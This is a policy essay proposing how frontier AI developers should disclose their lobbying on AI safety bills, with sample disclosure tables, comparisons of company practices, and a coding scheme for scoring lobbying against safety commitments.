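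Investors could test whether asking companies for misalignment reviews changes how they lobby. If they planned to ask 100 companies, they could pick 50 at random to ask this year, then compare how both groups lobbied before asking the other 50 next year. Random selection would make the groups similar on average, so a large difference would probably be due to the request.

If a reporting rule applies only to companies above a certain size, researchers can also estimate its effect by comparing companies just above the threshold with those just below it. This works only if there are many companies near the threshold and they cannot adjust their size to avoid the rule.

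Close shareholder votes could serve the same purpose, since a company where disclosure won 51% of the vote probably resembles one where it won 49%. But few votes on political disclosure come that close, and many companies agree to disclose before any vote.

Any of these studies would also need a measure of lobbying that disclosure doesn't change. When a company starts publishing its letters, a tracker finds more evidence, and the company's score can change even if its lobbying hasn't. If the letters are hostile to climate policy, the company will appear to have become more hostile when it has only become more open. Researchers could avoid this by using only records that are available whether or not the company discloses anything, such as the consultation responses that governments publish.

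### What shareholders have voted for

Shareholders who want more disclosure can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In the United States these votes are usually advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority. A proposal on climate lobbying from BNP Paribas Asset Management won a majority six times between 2020 and March 2022, when the Global Standard launched.

Votes reflect only part of the shareholder pressure on companies, because those that agree to act usually avoid a vote. Hodgson and Rembert counted more than 20 proposals on climate lobbying for 2022 meetings in the United States and Canada. Only four went to a vote, and shareholders withdrew most of the rest after companies promised progress.

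The Center for Political Accountability's model proposal on political spending came up at 29 companies in the 2026 season, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Ten agreed to adopt some or all of it. Support averaged 31.7% across twelve votes, down from 41% a year earlier, and exceeded 42.5% in four of them. That fall of nearly a quarter is substantial, even if some of it reflects a different set of companies, though the article calls support stable compared with most other environmental, social and governance topics.

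Companies also found it easier to keep proposals off the ballot. Securities and Exchange Commission staff had stopped telling companies whether they could safely leave a proposal out, and six companies decided on their own to exclude the center's proposal. A seventh said it would exclude the proposal but then largely adopted it, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article reports.

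The longer trend is towards disclosure. In 2025, 391 companies in the S&P 500 fully or partly disclosed or banned at least one type of political spending, up from 243 in 2015. Shareholder campaigns probably contributed, although there is no control group to confirm this either.

#### Founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta

Shareholder vote percentages are harder to interpret at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta, because some of their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half of Alphabet's. Microsoft has no founder with comparable control, so its results better reflect what shareholders as a whole want.

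Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal. Support cannot then exceed 40%, even if every other shareholder votes in favor. If everyone votes, support among the others is the reported percentage divided by the share of votes the founder doesn't hold:

support among other shareholders = reported support / (1 − founder's share)

A reported result of 20% would mean that half of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control were in favor (0.20/0.40). A result equal to the 2026 average of 31.7% would mean that 79% of them were. A proposal at Meta can therefore fail by a wide margin even when most of these votes are in favor, so a comparison with a proposal at Microsoft requires this adjustment.

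## What a frontier AI developer should disclose about its lobbying

A frontier AI developer should publish its position on each AI safety bill, its ties to associations that lobby on those bills, the money it spends on influence, and how its board oversees its lobbying. No developer publishes all of this today. The four-part standard proposed below draws on climate standards, evidence about how AI companies lobby, and the practices of companies that already disclose more than the law requires.

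The disclosure covers any bill, regulation or formal proposal that would create, weaken or override safety duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. An outside body, such as one that runs a lobbying tracker, should keep the list of these bills, because a company that chose its own could leave out those it would rather not report on. For each listed bill, the company either fills in an entry or states that neither its staff nor its hired lobbyists contacted officials about it. The statement is required because a missing entry could mean either that the company did not lobby or that it did not report its lobbying, whereas a written denial can be proved false, for example by a leaked letter.

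### Bill positions

| Field | What the company publishes | Reason | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and version | Bill number and date of the text it commented on | Amendments can turn a strict bill into a mild one | The legislature's website |
| Position | Support, support if amended, neutral, oppose unless amended, or oppose | Federal filings omit it | Letters, testimony, committee analyses |
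| Changes requested | Every change it asked for, in writing or aloud | "Support if amended" doesn't show whether the amendments would weaken the bill | The bill's sponsor; later amendments |
| Date | When it took the position, and each later change | Praise after the vote doesn't help a bill to pass | Dated letters and archived web pages |
| Documents sent | Letters, briefing papers and draft text | Summaries can mislead | Freedom of information requests |
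| Safety commitment concerned | The passage of its safety framework on the same subject | Readers can compare the two | Dated copies of the framework |

OpenAI already discloses some of its positions on specific bills. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports two Senate bills by number, one on deceptive AI content about candidates and one on guidance for election offices. In a policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) also backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 by name. But the agenda omits when that support began, so someone who read nothing else might think the company had supported SB 53 from the start, although in 2025 it had asked California's governor not to add state requirements.

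Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company says when it agrees with a policy and proposes an alternative when it disagrees. This practice would fit the standard well, and developers would also disclose their proposed alternatives in the documents field. The public saw Anthropic's draft federal bill in 2026 only because somebody leaked it.

Companies would need a new entry only when they contact officials about a new text, which answers the objection they will raise that bills change too fast for them to comment on every version. The requested changes supply the detail that a single label for a position leaves out. A company that has honestly changed its mind should have room to explain why, since the dates may embarrass it. It can black out trade secrets and personal details in documents if it marks where it did so. If a company cites the most flattering passage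 of its safety framework, anyone with a dated copy can point to a more relevant one.

Publishing the changes a company requests is the most contentious part, because it could weaken the company's negotiating position. Delaying publication, discussed below, would partly address this.

### Memberships

| Field | What the company publishes | Reason | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Every association it belongs to that lobbied on a listed bill | Associations oppose bills on which their members say nothing | The association's own member list and press releases |
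| Dues | Yearly amount, and the share spent on lobbying | Shows how much the company contributes to the lobbying | Other members' disclosures |
| Board seats | Which of its staff sit on boards or policy committees | A director has more say than an ordinary member | The association's website and tax return |
| Association's position | Its position on each listed bill, with a link to its letter | The company may not know it | The letter |
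| Dissent | Any objection the company made, with the date | Separates members that disagreed from those that went along | A public statement, or the objection itself |

According to GRI, companies sometimes support organizations whose policy positions they don't know. Filling in these fields would therefore inform the company as well as its critics.

An association's announcements can help confirm a company's membership. BSA, the software alliance that opposed SB 53, announced that OpenAI had joined and would add depth to its "worldwide policy advocacy". Board seats are easier to miss. Microsoft published a review of its associations' climate positions in January 2024, but InfluenceMap found that it left out a Microsoft executive's seat on the board of the US Chamber of Commerce. InfluenceMap also reported that a Google executive sat on the board of the California Chamber of Commerce, a seat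 Google appeared to have omitted from its answers to a climate survey. That chamber later opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. If the executive was still on the board by then, Google had a closer tie to that opposition than its membership list shows.

Companies may as well publish the exact dues they pay to trade associations. They are most likely to object that dues are confidential, but the amounts can sometimes be estimated closely from what companies already publish. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* gives its dues in bands, along with the exact portion that each association spent on lobbying and other non-deductible activities. Microsoft paid the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) between $100,000 and $499,000, of which $81,375 was non-deductible. Accenture's figures imply that 17.5% of its own payments to ITI went to lobbying. If the same percentage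 applied to Microsoft, it paid $81,375/0.175 = $465,000.

Long lists can have a different problem, a lack of detail about each group. Google names hundreds of groups, from the US Chamber of Commerce to a dance foundation, without giving their positions. When a US senator asked about associations, Meta pointed to its "representative list". Under the standard, developers would name fewer groups but disclose more about each. Microsoft has shown that this is feasible. An earlier version of its *Public policy engagement* summarized eight associations' positions on 11 climate policies.

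A company whose executive sits on an association's board to represent the whole industry can note that role in its disclosure. If it thinks only the association can state the association's position, it can link to the association's letter instead of paraphrasing it. Disclosing dissent is harder, because a member that publicizes every disagreement may lose influence inside the association. The company could wait until the association's letter is public before disclosing that it objected. It should then publish the text of its objection, because otherwise companies could falsely claim to have dissented.

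### Payments

| Line | What the company publishes | Reason | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firms | Name, quarterly fee and listed bills worked on | Links the money to particular bills | The firms' own filings |
| Associations | Anything paid on top of dues, such as money for a campaign | Dues can understate support | Tax returns, in part |
| Think tanks and universities | Recipient, amount and purpose | Officials may rely on research without knowing who paid for it | Recipients' donor lists |
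| Political contributions | One total, with a link to an itemized list | Some recipients need not name their donors | Election filings, in part |

Outsiders can already check the first line for federal lobbying. The Revolving Door Project listed four firms that OpenAI paid a total of $330,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The largest payment was $150,000 to Miller Strategies.

The standard needs its own definition of a payment because legal definitions give companies latitude in what they report. Google spent more than $21 million on federal lobbying in 2018, and its reported total fell by two-thirds over the next two years. It had fired several lobbying firms, but Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that a little-known legal strategy also contributed to the drop. A company should count the same things every year and disclose any change in its method.

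Political contributions get only one line because readers can learn little from them about lobbying on a particular bill, and other groups already track them. That line must still be complete. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, but an election tracker from Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counts $40 million from the company in two contributions. The tracker lists another $5.29 million from employees separately, as it should, because employees may not share the company's views. Anthropic also has an employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). AnthroPAC's donations should have their own subtotal.

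A company's executives can support political groups even when the company itself donates nothing. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Greg Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objected that the statement left out Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and was among those who advised on creating the group. A note under the political line should therefore name any political group that the company's senior policy staff helped to set up or run. Because this intrudes on their private politics, the requirement should cover only people who direct the company's lobbying.

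The other disclosures raise smaller difficulties. A firm on a monthly retainer can't sensibly split its fee among ten bills, so listing the bills is enough. An association may want to keep its campaign plans private, but the amount alone doesn't reveal them. Scholars may fear that a published payment will discredit honest work, but a hidden payment would do more damage if it came out. The company can also publish the terms of the grant, including whether it saw the results before publication.

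### Board oversight

The company should disclose the job title of whoever approves its position on each listed bill. Amodei said he had not read Anthropic's leaked draft, and a published approval rule would have shown whether anyone with authority over safety was supposed to see it first. Directors need not approve every letter themselves, as long as they decide who does.

The company should also publish its procedure for handling conflicts between a lobbying request and its safety framework. Lobbyists who want to weaken a legal duty that resembles one of the company's own commitments should first consult whoever is responsible for the framework. If the two sides disagree, a board committee should decide. This would be most useful at Google, where Demis Hassabis speaks about risk and a separate part of the corporation lobbies. The procedure will slow lobbyists down when a legislature is moving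 fast, but a company can require an answer within 48 hours.

Finally, the board should publish a yearly misalignment review covering the company's own lobbying and that of its associations. Experience with climate reviews suggests that few companies will admit to a conflict in their own lobbying. The review should therefore list every request that would have weakened a listed bill, whether or not the company sees a conflict, so that readers can judge for themselves.

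Outsiders can check very little of this part because board papers are private. They can compare the review with the bill entries, and shareholders or legislators can question the named executive. An outside auditor with access to minutes could confirm whether the committee met and what it decided.

Three large technology companies already involve their boards, to different degrees. At Google, a committee of independent directors reviews lobbying every year. At Microsoft, a board committee oversees policy work and receives formal reports twice a year. At Meta, a committee oversees the policy on political contributions, but the head of global policy is responsible for lobbying. None of the three descriptions mentions checking lobbying against safety commitments. The Responsible Lobbying Framework, as The Good Lobby summarizes it, goes further by calling for boards to oversee policy positions,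 hired lobbyists and the associations a company belongs to.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to review the company's lobbying. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trust, or the directors it elects, would need an explicit duty to review lobbying.

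### A sample entry

Rowan AI is an invented developer, and HB 210 is an invented state bill. As introduced, HB 210 would require outside testing of any frontier model before release, with fines of up to $5 million.

| Field | Rowan AI's entry |
|---|---|
| Bill and version | HB 210, text of February 3, 2027 |
| Position and date | Support if amended, February 20; full support for the amended text, May 6 |
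| Changes requested | (a) Let testing finish up to 60 days after release; (b) cover models that a company uses only internally; (c) cut the maximum fine to $1 million |
| Documents sent | Letter to the committee chair, February 20; draft text, March 4; note of a call with the sponsor, March 11 |
| Safety commitment concerned | Framework version 3, section 4: "Outside experts will test each frontier model before we release it" |
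| Association | Western Software Council |
| Dues | $200,000 a year, of which $36,000 goes to lobbying |
| Board seat | Rowan's head of policy |
| Association's position | Opposed, letter of March 2 |
| Dissent | Email to the association's board, February 27; public statement, March 5 |
| Lobbying firm | Hart & Vale, $60,000 for January to March, for work on HB 210 and two other bills |
| Other association payments | None |
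| Think tanks | $50,000 to the Model Policy Center for a paper on testing costs |
| Political contributions | Company: none. Employee committee: $4,000 to state candidates |
| Approval | Head of policy, February 18 |
| Conflict procedure | Head of safety objected to (a) on February 24; board committee withdrew it on March 25 |
| Misalignment review | Lists (a) and (c) as weakening requests, and (a) as a conflict with section 4 |

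The label "support if amended" would have concealed most of this. Rowan asked legislators to drop the requirement for testing before release, although it had promised to do such testing. That request stood for 33 days. Rowan also asked them to extend the bill to internal models, which would have made it stricter. Its February 20 letter may have cited the Model Policy Center's paper, and a legislator would want to know that Rowan paid for the paper.

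An outsider could check the fee against Hart & Vale's state filing, if the state requires one, ask the sponsor about the call, and read the association's letter, which would be public. Outsiders couldn't rule out a second, unrecorded call in which Rowan asked for something else, but the sponsor and Rowan's staff would know about it, which makes a false entry risky.

The entry also shows a company behaving fairly well. The head of safety caught the conflict, though only after the letter was sent, and the board acted on it. A company would have little reason to publish such an entry if it expected readers to notice only the conflict.

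### What companies publish now

The table compares the draft with what five companies publish on their policy, governance and investor pages. Microsoft, which sells AI but is not one of the five frontier developers covered here, discloses more about its payments than they do. "None found" again marks a gap in the public record.

| | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
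| Positions on AI safety bills | Some, in announcements and letters | General principles | General principles | Yearly policy agenda | Three state laws by name |
| Changes requested | Some, as in its SB 1047 letters | None found | None found | None found | None in its agenda |
| Associations | None found | Recipients of the largest payments | "Representative list" | Those paid $25,000 or more | Separate page on memberships |
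| Dues | None found | None found | None found | Bands, plus lobbying share | Not on its main policy page |
| Associations' positions | None found | None found | None found | On climate only | Not on its main policy page |
| Political money | Announced a $20 million gift | State and local gifts, updated quarterly | State gifts, updated twice a year | Lists covering six months each | Says it gives none to super PACs or candidates |
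| Board's role in lobbying | None found | Yearly review | Contributions policy only | Reports twice a year | Not on its main policy page |
| Misalignment review on AI | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has headings for direct lobbying, memberships, and political committees and nonprofits. These closely match three of the standard's subjects, so OpenAI could add the missing fields to the existing document.

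Meta's page shows that the company is vague about AI by choice. Meta says it wants a children's safety law requiring app stores to verify ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app, but on AI it asks for "smart regulation", which doesn't commit it to any specific policy.

Microsoft's disclosures also have weaknesses. The newest membership list on its *Public policy engagement* page covers the 2024 fiscal year, so an investor would learn about dues long after the lobbying. Microsoft reviews each year whether its associations fit its own policy agenda and business interests, so an association that fought an AI safety law could easily pass if Microsoft also opposed the law.

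### Would state laws or a stock listing require any of this?

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate what developers disclose about their models but don't cover lobbying. A developer could still use these laws to make part of the standard binding. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company included its conflict procedure in its framework, violating the procedure might be illegal. No court has considered this, and cautious lawyers would probably advise keeping lobbying out of the framework to avoid the risk.

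A frontier AI developer that listed on a US stock market would have to publish financial reports, describe serious risks to the business and give shareholders information about directors, but securities rules would not make it publish its positions on bills or its association dues. Alphabet has been listed since 2004 (as Google until 2015), and its shareholders have still had to ask for such details. In one proposal, reproduced by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, shareholders requested a yearly report on Alphabet's lobbying payments, with each amount and recipient, and on how the board oversees them.

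Anthropic filed to list on Nasdaq in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a shareholder proposal they opposed could not pass, as at Meta. The filing also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some Nasdaq rules on independent directors. Anthropic would not need a fully independent nominating committee like the one that reviews lobbying at Google.

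Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An account of its lobbying would fit in that report, but the law doesn't require one.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported in October that observers expected it to list in 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Investors will soon be able to question all five developers or their parent companies at annual meetings, which makes a common standard more useful.

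### Objections to the standard as a whole

#### Harm to negotiation

Legislators and companies often reach agreement by suggesting ideas that neither would defend in public. Amodei's account of SB 1047 describes this kind of negotiation. A company that had to publish each idea immediately might stop offering compromises, or ask for more than it wanted to look tough.

Delayed publication would protect most of it. A company could publish its position on a bill within a week of telling officials, but hold back its requested changes and documents for 60 days or until the governor or president signed or vetoed the bill, whichever came first. Under this rule, Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 could have stayed private while the committee amended the bill in August, and would have come out in September, the month Newsom vetoed it.

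Because of the delay, opponents of a change might learn of it too late to argue against it. But at present they often never learn of it. Even late publication would reveal which developer, by Amodei's account, became neutral on SB 53 only once the bill was weaker. Under the standard, a company would also disclose only what it requested, not what it would have settled for.

#### Talks on national security

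Developers talk to governments about military contracts, cyberattacks and export controls, and some of those talks are secret for good reasons. A standard that required developers to disclose these secret talks would be dangerous, and companies would rightly ignore it.

Most such talks fall outside the standard because they don't concern a listed bill. The rest could be handled as in SB 53, which lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents for reasons that include national security, but requires them to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. A lobbying entry could similarly name the agency and general subject but withhold the details for a year. A board committee should have to approve any longer delay.

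Exceptions to disclosure need to be narrow. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports transparency about data centers, with exceptions for security, "commercial sensitivities, trade secrets, and proprietary information". An exception for commercial sensitivity would make a lobbying standard ineffective, because a company could apply it to almost any request that might save it money.

#### Political retaliation

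A government may punish companies for positions it dislikes. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This fear is reasonable after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Disclosure would add little to this danger for a company that already states its views publicly, but more for one that privately supports a safety law the administration opposes. Such a company might stay silent to avoid disclosure, and the law would have one fewer supporter. Delaying disclosure helps only if officials are less angry by then, so this objection has no complete answer. But officials usually know who lobbied them even without public disclosure.

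#### Compelled speech

A voluntary standard raises no constitutional problem in the United States, but a law requiring the same disclosures might, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak.

Courts have upheld much compulsory lobbying disclosure. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying law but interpreted it to cover only direct contact with Congress. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld a rule that lobbying groups must name the organizations that fund and help plan their lobbying. But courts have ruled against other kinds of compulsory disclosure. In 2021, the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. In 2024, an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to explain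 how they define hate speech and disinformation.

A law would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it required companies to disclose only facts, such as the bill, the date, the side taken and the payments. The misalignment review is the part most open to challenge, because it would make a company give an opinion on whether it had contradicted itself. Legislators could leave the review voluntary and lose little, since outsiders can use the disclosed facts to do their own.

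#### The burden on small firms

A start-up with one policy employee can't fill in 17 fields for every bill. The full standard should apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold in SB 53. Smaller developers could publish their positions, their requested changes and the documents they sent, which they already have on file.

Large companies will also want a minimum payment below which they don't have to name an association. Hodgson and Rembert found that companies asked investors why disclosing only contributions above $100,000 wasn't enough. Microsoft's 2024 list names 20 associations, five of which received $100,000 or more. Those five accounted for about 70% of the non-deductible spending on the list, so a $100,000 threshold would have covered most of that spending but left out 15 of the associations.

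One of the 15 missing names would be Tech:NYC, which asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Microsoft paid it less than $100,000, and only $3,600 of that was non-deductible. A $25,000 minimum is reasonable for associations in general, but it shouldn't apply to one that took a position on a listed bill, because sending a letter to a governor costs almost nothing.

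## How to score a company's lobbying against its safety positions

A tracker should give each company three scores: one for how fully it discloses its lobbying, one for how well its lobbying matches its own public statements, and one for how far it supports laws that impose safety duties. The third is the hardest to score because it needs an outside benchmark, and AI policy has no counterpart to the climate science that LobbyMap uses.

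### Why climate science works as a benchmark

The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that they don't tell governments which policies to adopt. LobbyMap can still use them because governments have agreed on a temperature goal and researchers have modeled many ways of meeting it. According to InfluenceMap, the IPCC analyzed more than 1,500 scenarios for its 2022 report on cutting emissions and classified each by how much warming it would probably lead to. LobbyMap's analysts look for what the scenarios that meet the goal have in common, and give high scores to company positions that fit.

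An AI version would need an agreed goal, such as a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, and models that estimate how much a rule on audits or liability would lower that chance. Governments have not agreed on such a goal, and nobody has credible models of this kind. A tracker therefore needs a different benchmark, and there are four obvious candidates.

### Four possible benchmarks

#### The company's own commitments

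Climate investors already accept a company's own standard to some extent. For example, InfluenceMap (2024) will assess a company's review of its lobbying even if the review uses the company's own criteria instead of the 1.5°C goal.

Scoring a company's lobbying only against its own commitments favors companies that promise less, because they have less to contradict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety frameworks that developers had published by the end of 2025. In its framework, OpenAI covered AI systems that improve themselves and promised to halt development at the most dangerous level until it had adequate safeguards. Meta covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not self-improvement. If both companies had lobbied against a law making such a halt compulsory, only OpenAI would have contradicted its framework,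 so a tracker that used only this benchmark would have marked down OpenAI and not Meta.

A company can also promise to do something without promising to support a law that requires it. It may test its models but sincerely believe that a legal duty to test them would lock in a bad method. That position is awkward but not dishonest, so it should lower the company's score less than telling the public one thing and legislators the opposite.

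#### The text of proposed laws

Bills are precise, dated and public, so two people can usually agree on whether a company supported one. But a tracker that used bills as its benchmark would have to treat every safety bill as good. For example, a company would lose points for reasonably opposing a safety bill that made developers file a long monthly report that no official would read.

LobbyMap avoids the worst of this problem by setting conditions on which proposals count. Any legislator can write an AI bill, and no scientific body screens these bills. They also conflict with each other. Someone who wants to keep Illinois's audits has good reason to oppose a federal bill that would override them with weaker rules, but this benchmark would count that opposition as hostility to safety.

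A tracker also can't yet use the laws' results to judge which ones deserve support. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and a new South Korean law will affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. But the report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and neither it nor its panel endorses any approach to regulation.

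It does discuss policy in general terms. It reports that some researchers think outside audits could make up for the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Companies could cite this dilemma to argue either for delaying a law or for passing one.

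The United Nations will not fill the gap. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but limited its yearly report to a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. That warning is a reason to act, but it doesn't show whether annual audits are better than audits every four months. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, under the same limit.

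The lack of recommendations is only part of the problem, since the IPCC works under a similar restriction. A report without recommendations could still serve as a benchmark if there were an agreed goal and findings on which measures would meet it.

Both reports are still useful for checking facts. If a company told legislators that criminals do not yet use AI in cyberattacks, a tracker could cite Bengio and colleagues' finding that they do. Such checks need care because the 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

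#### An expert panel

Unlike the other three benchmarks, experts can judge whether a particular clause would help. They can also respond to a new bill within days. But the result depends on which experts are asked.

Suppose seven experts rate a proposed licensing rule from −2 (harmful) to +2 (very useful). Three give it +2 because they fear a catastrophe, and four give it −1 because they think it would entrench the largest companies. The average is (3×2 − 4×1)/7 = +0.3, so the panel is mildly in favor. If a skeptic replaces one of the supporters, the average becomes (2×2 − 5×1)/7 = −0.1. A company that had lobbied against licensing would then agree with the benchmark instead of disagreeing with it.

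Choosing experts with varied views helps, but someone still has to decide how much variety is enough. A lobbying tracker should publish each expert's ratings, which the Future of Life Institute does not do, so that readers can at least see whether an average combines very different ratings.

### A benchmark that readers can change

None of the four is enough to score a company alone, but each can help with part of the task. The company's own statements can serve as the benchmark for consistency. The benchmark for support can be a short published list of safety duties, which an expert panel chooses before it knows what companies will say about them. The tracker can then use the text of each bill to check whether a company's request would add to a duty or reduce it. The international reports can help check factual claims.

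The list might start with seven duties, all of which appear in laws or proposals that American legislators have considered:

- publishing a safety framework and following it;
- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
- submitting to independent audits;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting whistleblowers;
- facing penalties or liability for dangerous conduct;
- obeying a government order to stop using a dangerous model.

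Choosing these duties is a value judgment, and the tracker's publisher should say so. LobbyMap's claim to be "policy neutral" would not be credible here. The publisher can instead release the underlying data, so that a reader who thinks liability does more harm than good can drop it from the list, or reverse its sign, and recalculate every score. The publisher should also label the score "support for safety law", because a company that opposes a useless duty will score low even though it may be right.

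### Three scores, published separately

| Score | What it compares | What a high score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company's published entries with the fields in the disclosure standard | That it lobbied for anything good |
| Consistency | Its lobbying with its own public statements | That it has promised much |
| Support for safety law | Its lobbying, and its associations' lobbying, with the list of duties | That the laws would work |

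Disclosure can be scored for each bill by giving the company one point for every complete field and half a point for every partial one. A company that completes nine of the standard's 17 fields, partly fills in four and leaves four blank gets 11 points out of 17, or 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. An early version of LobbyMap similarly gave a middle score for partial disclosure. According to InfluenceMap, a company that listed all its trade associations without describing their positions scored 0 on a scale from −2 to +2. If any entry turns out to be false, the company should get no points for that bill, since otherwise it could raise its score by inventing answers.

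To score consistency, the tracker compares each piece of lobbying with the company's statements in force on that date, plus any it withdrew in the previous year. Without the extra year, a company could withdraw a promise and lobby against it the next day. The tracker should print the number of testable commitments beside the score, so that readers can judge whether a score of 90 on three commitments is more impressive than 80 on 25.

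Support needs two figures, an organization score and a relationship score, because a company's own lobbying can differ sharply from that of its associations.

### The case for a single grade

A single grade has advantages. Most people will read only one headline about the tracker, and "OpenAI gets a C" makes a better headline than three numbers with caveats. Executives care about rankings, so a grade may put more pressure on them. It also stops a company from advertising its best score and ignoring the others. And if the tracker doesn't combine the scores, journalists will probably combine them anyway, with worse weights.

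Averaging several imperfect measures of the same thing also cancels out some of their errors, which is why an exam has more than one question.

Disclosure, consistency and support measure different things. Alder and Cedar, the invented companies that lobbied on an audit bill, would get the same average score, although Alder openly fought the audits and Cedar secretly supported them. An investor worried about hidden lobbying would rightly rank Alder higher, while a campaigner who wants an audit law passed would rightly rank Cedar higher. A single grade can't serve them both, and choosing its weights would mean deciding whose concern matters more.

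The tracker can keep some of the benefits of a grade without giving one. It can show all the scores in one graphic, forbid quoting one score without the others in its terms of use, and let readers set their own weights on its website. This would still get less press coverage than a letter grade, which is a real drawback, but a company's response to an ambiguous grade would be hard to predict. For example, it might raise a C by publishing more letters without changing what they ask for.

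### A coding guide

Analysts should score one duty in one version of a bill at a time. A letter that comments on both audits and penalties gets two scores. The tracker averages the scores within each bill before it averages across bills, so ten letters about one bill don't outweigh a single letter about another.

The scale runs from −2 to +2, like LobbyMap's. The tracker converts an average code *s* to a score from 0 to 100 using the formula 25 × (*s* + 2).

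| Code | Score | What the company did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 100 | Urged officials to adopt the duty, asked for a stronger version, or fought a bill that would weaken it | Anthropic opposed SB 3444, the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters |
| +1 | 75 | Supported the duty in general or hedged terms | OpenAI's policy agenda backed SB 315, the Illinois audit law, by name |
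| 0 | 50 | Took a position with an unclear or mixed effect on the duty | Meta called for "smart regulation" of AI |
| −1 | 25 | Objected mildly, or offered support on conditions that would weaken the duty | Anthropic's July 2024 "Support if Amended" letter on SB 1047, which asked to remove penalties for violations that had not caused harm |
| −2 | 0 | Opposed the duty or asked officials to remove it | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 |

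#### "Support if amended"

When a company's position is labeled "support if amended", analysts should list the changes it asked for and base the code on what each would do to the duty, not on the label. The code is −1 if the changes would narrow the duty and −2 if they would delete it. A company that offers support only if legislators make the duty stricter gets +2. Requests to correct a drafting error or clarify a definition do not change the code.

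Rowan AI, the invented company in the sample disclosure entry, wrote a letter asking legislators to allow testing to finish after a model's release (−1), cut the maximum fine (−1) and extend the bill to models that a company uses only internally (+2). The average for the letter is 0, which converts to a score of 50. A reader who saw only the 50 might think that Rowan had no strong views, so the tracker should display the three codes below the score.

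Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 is harder to score because the company leaned towards the amended bill but didn't ask the governor to sign it. Under the guide, the letter scores +1, recorded separately from the −1 for July.

#### Bills that add some duties and remove others

A company that endorses a federal bill that would preempt state law gets a positive code for each duty the bill would create and a negative code for each state duty it would abolish. If the federal version of a duty is weaker than the state version, that duty is coded −1. This distinguishes a company that would trade state audits for strict federal ones from a company that wants no audits anywhere.

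Some conduct doesn't fit a five-point scale. LobbyMap's early method let analysts add a red or blue mark for extreme acts, such as funding a group that obstructs climate policy. An AI tracker could mark a company that drafted a whole bill or paid for a campaign against a bill's sponsor. The mark would point readers to the evidence without changing the score.

#### Coding consistency

Analysts give the same letter a separate score for consistency. The score is +2 if the company asked legislators for what it had publicly said the law should require, and −2 if it asked for the opposite. The score is −1 if the company asked to weaken a duty that resembles one of its own voluntary promises. If the company has never publicly addressed the subject, analysts leave the score blank.

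The two codes can have opposite signs. Birch, the invented company whose lobbying against audits matched its stated view, would get −2 for support and +2 for consistency.

### Two coders and a measure of their agreement

Two people should code every item independently, with the company's name blacked out where possible. A third person settles disagreements. The tracker should publish both original codes and the final one, because items the coders disagreed on are weaker evidence.

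The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that both people coded the same way, but it can be badly misleading when most items belong to one category. Suppose two coders sort 100 letters into supportive and hostile. Each labels 90 supportive and ten hostile, and they agree on 86. That is only four more than they would be expected to agree on if each had labeled 90% of the letters supportive at random.

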